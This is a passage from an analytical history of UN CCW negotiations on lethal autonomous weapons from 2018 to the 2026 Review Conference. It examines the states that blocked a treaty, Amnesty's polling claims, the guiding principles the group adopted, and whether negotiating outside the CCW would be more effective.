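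Neither the campaign nor the firmest opponents of a treaty were keen on the declaration, although a number of Western states, among them Belgium and Spain, supported it. Before the April session, the campaign had advised states to resist anything short of a binding instrument, presumably because a declaration could become a substitute for one. In November 2017, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had strongly opposed even political commitments, so the declaration went further than they were willing to accept.

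Other states wanted to work with existing law and proposed sharing information and good practice, especially on legal reviews of new weapons. Australia submitted a paper describing its review process. Such sharing could improve reviews by governments that already take them seriously, but each state would still judge its own weapons. Some delegations thought no further legal measures were necessary because international humanitarian law applied in full.

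### Why the opponents refused

The most common objection was about timing. In November 2017 the United States and the United Kingdom said it was "too early" to support a prohibition. Israel cited the weapons' "futuristic nature" and the wide differences of opinion about them, and concluded that states should move carefully and in small steps. In August 2018 Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States argued that concrete action would be "premature", according to Boulanin and colleagues.

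Russia and the United States also did not want to negotiate before the group had a working definition and a common understanding of the problem. This was a serious objection because the descriptions collected in the chair's summary differed widely. One would cover any system that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which could include missile defences that navies already use. Another would cover only a system that begins complex self-learning after launch. A government entering negotiations could not tell whether a treaty might ban a weapon it relied on or only one that nobody had built.

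States can settle a definition of autonomous weapons during negotiations, as the campaign recommended for the similar dispute over meaningful human control. They had been discussing these weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Under the consensus rule, the governments that insisted on having one before negotiations could also block its adoption. Their demand may have been sincere, but it let them postpone negotiations indefinitely. Austria, Brazil, Chile and Cuba warned that technology would meanwhile overtake the CCW.

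The United Kingdom made a more unusual argument against a treaty. It told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2017 that lethal autonomous weapons "do not and may never exist", and that any weapon meeting the British definition would break international humanitarian law anyway. If so, a treaty using that definition would have restricted the United Kingdom very little. Its objection makes more sense if it was worried that other states would write a broader definition. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee recommended that the government change its definition.

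Russia spoke more openly about defence. At the same UN committee, it praised the CCW for balancing humanitarian concerns against the "legitimate defense interests" of states, and rejected any attempt to speed up the talks or impose preventive limits. An agreed definition would not have removed that objection, because a government that expects these weapons to be useful has a reason to oppose a ban however precisely it defines them.

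### What the group agreed in August

Delegates spent the last two days of the August session negotiating the group's report, late into the evening. According to Boulanin and colleagues, they disagreed about definitions, about the next steps and about whether to describe the problems as merely "potential". They also disputed whether human rights were relevant. In the end they adopted ten "possible guiding principles", without prejudice to later discussions. The principles included the following:

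- International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems.
- Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
- Developers should consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists.
- Measures taken under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

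In a speech published by Human Rights Watch, Wareham later told the annual meeting that the principle on human responsibility was "the most significant take-away" of the year. The principle is considerably weaker than what Amnesty had requested, because a commander can be responsible for what a weapon does without controlling whom it attacks. Elsewhere in the UN report, states accepted that responsibility "could extend" to intervening in a weapon's operation if necessary, but only as far as possible or feasible.

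The agreed conclusions mention the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and ethics, but not human rights law or policing. Abdul Rahim's request on law enforcement therefore had no visible effect on them.

Some delegations had asked for a stronger mandate, and others wanted to keep the existing one. The group recommended ten more days of meetings in 2019, in almost the same words states had used for 2018. The report lists the proposal from Austria, Brazil and Chile as one of several options.

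### The annual meeting of November 2018

The annual meeting, held from 21 to 23 November, could still have gone further than the group's recommendation. By then El Salvador and Morocco had brought the number of states calling for a ban to 28. Three of these, Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe, had not joined the CCW, so 25 of its 125 parties were calling for a ban. More states supported negotiations, but some governments were still forming a position and wanted more time.

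Russia and the United States still held that the group needed a definition first. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), Wareham writes that both countries, along with Australia, Israel and South Korea, repeatedly dismissed calls for negotiations during the year. The same five governments had called action premature in August. Wareham does not list France and the United Kingdom, which Amnesty had also criticised, although neither supported a treaty.

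The meeting renewed the discussion mandate but, at Russia's insistence, cut the group's time for 2019 from ten days to seven. The states that wanted more time had little to bargain with, since the alternative was no mandate at all. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2018) lists Russia as speaking 14 times while delegates considered and adopted the final report, more than any other country. The final report also covered other weapons and the convention's finances, so some of those interventions may not have concerned autonomous weapons. Amnesty is not among the listed speakers.

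Ljupco Jivan Gjorjinski of North Macedonia was to succeed Gill as chair of the group. It would meet for three fewer days than in 2018 and would still have no authority to draft a treaty.

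## 2019 to 2026: criticism of the blocking states and what followed

On 22 January 2019, two months after the annual meeting, Abdul Rahim said the states blocking a ban on killer robots were "totally out of step with public opinion". Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows* (2019), the press release that quotes Abdul Rahim as Acting Deputy Director of Amnesty Tech, based this claim on a new opinion poll. Abdul Rahim said there was still time to halt the development and spread of the weapons, though not for long, and that governments should "urgently begin negotiating a new treaty".

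### What the poll measured

Ipsos, a market research company, surveyed 18,795 adults online in 26 countries in late 2018, about 500 to 1,000 in each. It described weapons that, unlike existing drones, would select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked people how they felt about their use in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…* (2019) reported that 61 per cent were opposed, 22 per cent were in favour and 17 per cent were unsure. In a similar poll of 23 countries in January 2017, 56 per cent had been opposed.

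The campaign, which had a stake in the result, commissioned the poll through Human Rights Watch. Ipsos published the full question, which is fairly neutral but mentions neither the weapons' possible benefits nor the possibility that an enemy might have them.

The three countries added since 2017 were Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, according to Human Rights Watch. Adding them doesn't explain the increase, because the average of the national figures is 61 per cent with or without them. Ipsos had also reworded the question slightly, which may have affected the results. The national results changed much more than the total. Opposition in China rose by 24 percentage points in less than two years, while in Russia, which had just blocked negotiations, it fell by ten. Many respondents probably had no settled opinion. Ipsos also warned that its samples in ten countries, including China, Russia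 and Israel, were more affluent and connected than the general population.

Amnesty named four governments that had refused to support treaty negotiations. In South Korea, 74 per cent of people opposed the weapons, as did 59 per cent in Russia and 52 per cent in the United States, and far fewer in each country were in favour. In Israel, 41 per cent were opposed and 41 per cent in favour. Abdul Rahim's remark therefore fits three of the four governments, if opposing the weapons counts as supporting a ban.

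Amnesty wrote that people opposed the "development" of autonomous weapons, but Ipsos had asked about their use. A person may oppose an army's use of these weapons but still want it to have them in case an enemy does, which is close to China's official position. Ipsos also did not ask about a treaty or policing. The poll shows widespread unease about using these weapons in war, but not majority support for the total ban that Amnesty wanted.

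Public opinion also depends on the circumstances. The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments with American adults, published in 2016 as *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*. People were more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Governments that oppose a ban make both arguments. The Ipsos respondents had heard neither, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would think in a crisis.

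### Which governments were in the way

Amnesty listed six obstructing governments in August 2018 and four in January 2019. The table compares the two lists with the positions those governments had taken, and adds Australia, which was on neither list.

| State | August 2018 | January 2019 | Its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Named | Named | Called action premature, then blocked negotiations in November 2018 |
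| United States | Named | Named | Called action premature and wanted a definition first |
| Israel | Named | Named | Called action premature |
| South Korea | Named | Named | Called action premature |
| France | Named | Not named | Opposed a ban but proposed a political declaration with Germany |
| United Kingdom | Named | Named only as a developer of the technology | Said in 2017 that it was too early to support a prohibition |
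| Australia | Not named | Not named | Called action premature |

Amnesty's two lists differ partly because they used different criteria. In August, Amnesty criticised governments that were obstructing a treaty and developing the weapons. In January, it named those that had "indicated" at the November meeting that they would not support negotiations. Human Rights Watch published the same four names. The shorter list is fairer to France, which wanted some kind of agreed commitment, but both lists leave out Australia, whose position was close to South Korea's. In neither list did Amnesty distinguish governments that disliked the idea of a treaty from the one that used the consensus rule to stop it. Human Rights Watch did, and attributed both the block and the shorter meeting time to Russia.

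In the 2019 chapter, Abdul Rahim criticised the United Kingdom on different grounds. The British government said it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Abdul Rahim argued that it had defined them so narrowly that the promise barely restricted it. Under the Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, an autonomous system must be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". A drone that searches an area, recognises vehicles by their shape and fires without anyone's approval does not understand its commander's intentions, so the ministry could call it automated and build it without breaking the promise.

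Abdul Rahim's criticism of the British distinction holds, because a system can follow predictable rules without a person deciding whom to attack. The doctrine's rationale was that an automated system follows set rules, so people who know the rules can predict what it will do. The government also said that its weapons would always be under human control and that existing law was sufficient. When the House of Lords committee asked for a definition closer to those of other countries, the ministry replied in 2018 that it had no plans to change its own. In 2022 the ministry moved closer to the campaign's concern by saying that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" were unacceptable, though it still saw no need for a treaty.

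### Eleven guiding principles

The GGE met for five days in March 2019 and two in August. Much of the discussion repeated that of 2018. The group kept the ten principles of 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction. Under the new principle, this interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. It may take various forms and occur at different stages of a weapon's life, and its extent should depend on the circumstances and the weapon.

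This was the closest the group came to a rule on human control, but it is much weaker than one. A state could satisfy it through careful design, testing and training, without anyone supervising the attack itself. The wording suited the United States, which had long described human judgment in similar terms.

At their annual meeting in November 2019, states endorsed the eleven principles and gave the group ten more days of talks in 2020, with further sessions in 2021. They did not adopt a negotiating mandate. The group was to work on the "normative and operational framework" for autonomous weapons, a phrase that could describe a treaty or a manual of good practice.

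Abdul Rahim had said in the January statement that only a new treaty prohibiting the weapons could help ensure respect for international law and address the ethical and security concerns. The principles fell short of this because they placed no new obligations on governments. But the rule that responsibility cannot pass to a machine was kept in the text that the group adopted seven years later, so negotiators of a treaty would at least have some agreed wording to start from.

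### From the failure of 2021 to a draft text

The group was supposed to prepare a report for the Review Conference of December 2021. It could not agree on one, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, and the chair published a personal summary instead. The conference adopted no negotiating mandate and gave the group ten more days of talks in 2022. In *Road to nowhere* (2022), the campaigner Ray Acheson described the report that followed as "hollowed out". The first draft had contained many elements of a legal response, supported by most participating delegations, but little of this remained in the final version.

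Supporters of a treaty also raised the subject in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four, and in 2025 it held consultations in New York. The resolutions are not binding, but they let governments show their support without Russia's consent. The Assembly can also look beyond armed conflict, so it could consider the police weapons that Abdul Rahim and Amnesty had tried to raise in Geneva. The sponsors of the resolutions were careful not to abandon the CCW talks in Geneva. The 2025 resolution included a request that CCW states finish their text "with a view to future negotiation", as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted.

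That text came from a mandate adopted in November 2023. CCW states told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" and to report to the next Review Conference. They gave it three years, which the Government of the Netherlands described as a first. Successive versions of the draft became known as the rolling text. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on that basis. By August 2026 more than 70 had said so, 66 of them parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

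The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on the conference documents, summarises the elements. They describe an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without intervention by an operator, and exclude cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. To comply with the law of war, states should:

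- use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation as appropriate;
- make it possible to deactivate the weapon where feasible;
- guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.

After 12 years of talks, states had agreed on a description of the weapons, something Russia and the United States had demanded before any negotiations. But the elements mostly restate existing law. The ICRC complained that the group had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. It said a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects had wide support but was left out of the final text.

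### The Review Conference of November 2026

There were three proposals for the next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the subject, proposed allowing a year longer. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could update such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

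Some governments that had opposed a ban in 2018 had changed sides. Belgium co-sponsored the seven-state proposal. On 22 October, France and Germany, which had once proposed a declaration instead of a treaty, joined about 50 states in calling for a negotiating mandate. The United Kingdom did not join them, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). A week later, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

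The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over procedure. Russia objected to the rules, and states never adopted them or an agenda. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced its count in the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the figure at around 100 in a report that The News International published as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

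Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed over the last two days. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates reportedly said behind closed doors. Schialer's draft called for states to negotiate a protocol. During Friday night the supporters of a treaty gradually retreated to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they dropped any reference to binding force, but kept the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed and the final verb was "elaborate".

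According to 日本時事新聞, the adopted final document instructs the GGE to draw up an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The group will meet for ten days a year and report to the annual meeting of 2028. The report must recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. This is some progress on the previous mandate, which was only to produce elements of an instrument. But it postpones the main dispute by two years, and the group will again need consensus to settle it. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that favoured new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

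### Would a treaty made elsewhere work better?

The consensus rule explains the 2026 result much better than the 2018 one. In November 2018, only a fifth of the CCW's parties were calling for a ban. Human Rights Watch maintained that most states at that meeting wanted to negotiate, but a vote might still have failed. By 2026 the CCW had 128 parties, and 98 states supported a binding instrument, so a vote would very probably have started negotiations even if it had required a two-thirds majority.

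Critics conclude that the consensus rule gives a few military powers a veto over everyone else. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, said it had produced an "empty agreement". Defenders reply that those powers' weapons matter most. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules would be effective only if states agreed on them by consensus and the countries with advanced technology took part. If Japan joined a protocol without Russia, China and North Korea, it would accept limits that those neighbours had not.

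States have twice negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW. In 1996 CCW states tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a ban in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. Human Rights Watch cited both treaties in January 2019 as a model for autonomous weapons.

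The landmine treaty changed a great deal without those countries. More than 160 states joined it, members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade nearly stopped. But the landmine and cluster munitions treaties held up less well once a major power outside them went to war. Russia has used both kinds of weapon extensively in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. These withdrawals are good evidence for Japan's argument.

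In 2011, however, the CCW failed to adopt a protocol on cluster munitions that the United States supported and that would have covered some of the largest stockpiles. The protocol was weaker than the 2008 treaty, and it failed because many states thought it would undermine that treaty. The consensus rule therefore also blocked the kind of agreement that the CCW's defenders promise, one that would have bound major powers.

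Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban in this way than landmines. Inspectors can count mines as an army destroys them, but a software update might turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one. A government that feared that others would cheat would have more reason to stay out or to leave. Still, the CCW talks have so far produced no binding rules, and a separate treaty would bind the states that joined it. The treaty could also cover policing, which Abdul Rahim accused governments in 2018 of overlooking and which a CCW protocol would leave out.
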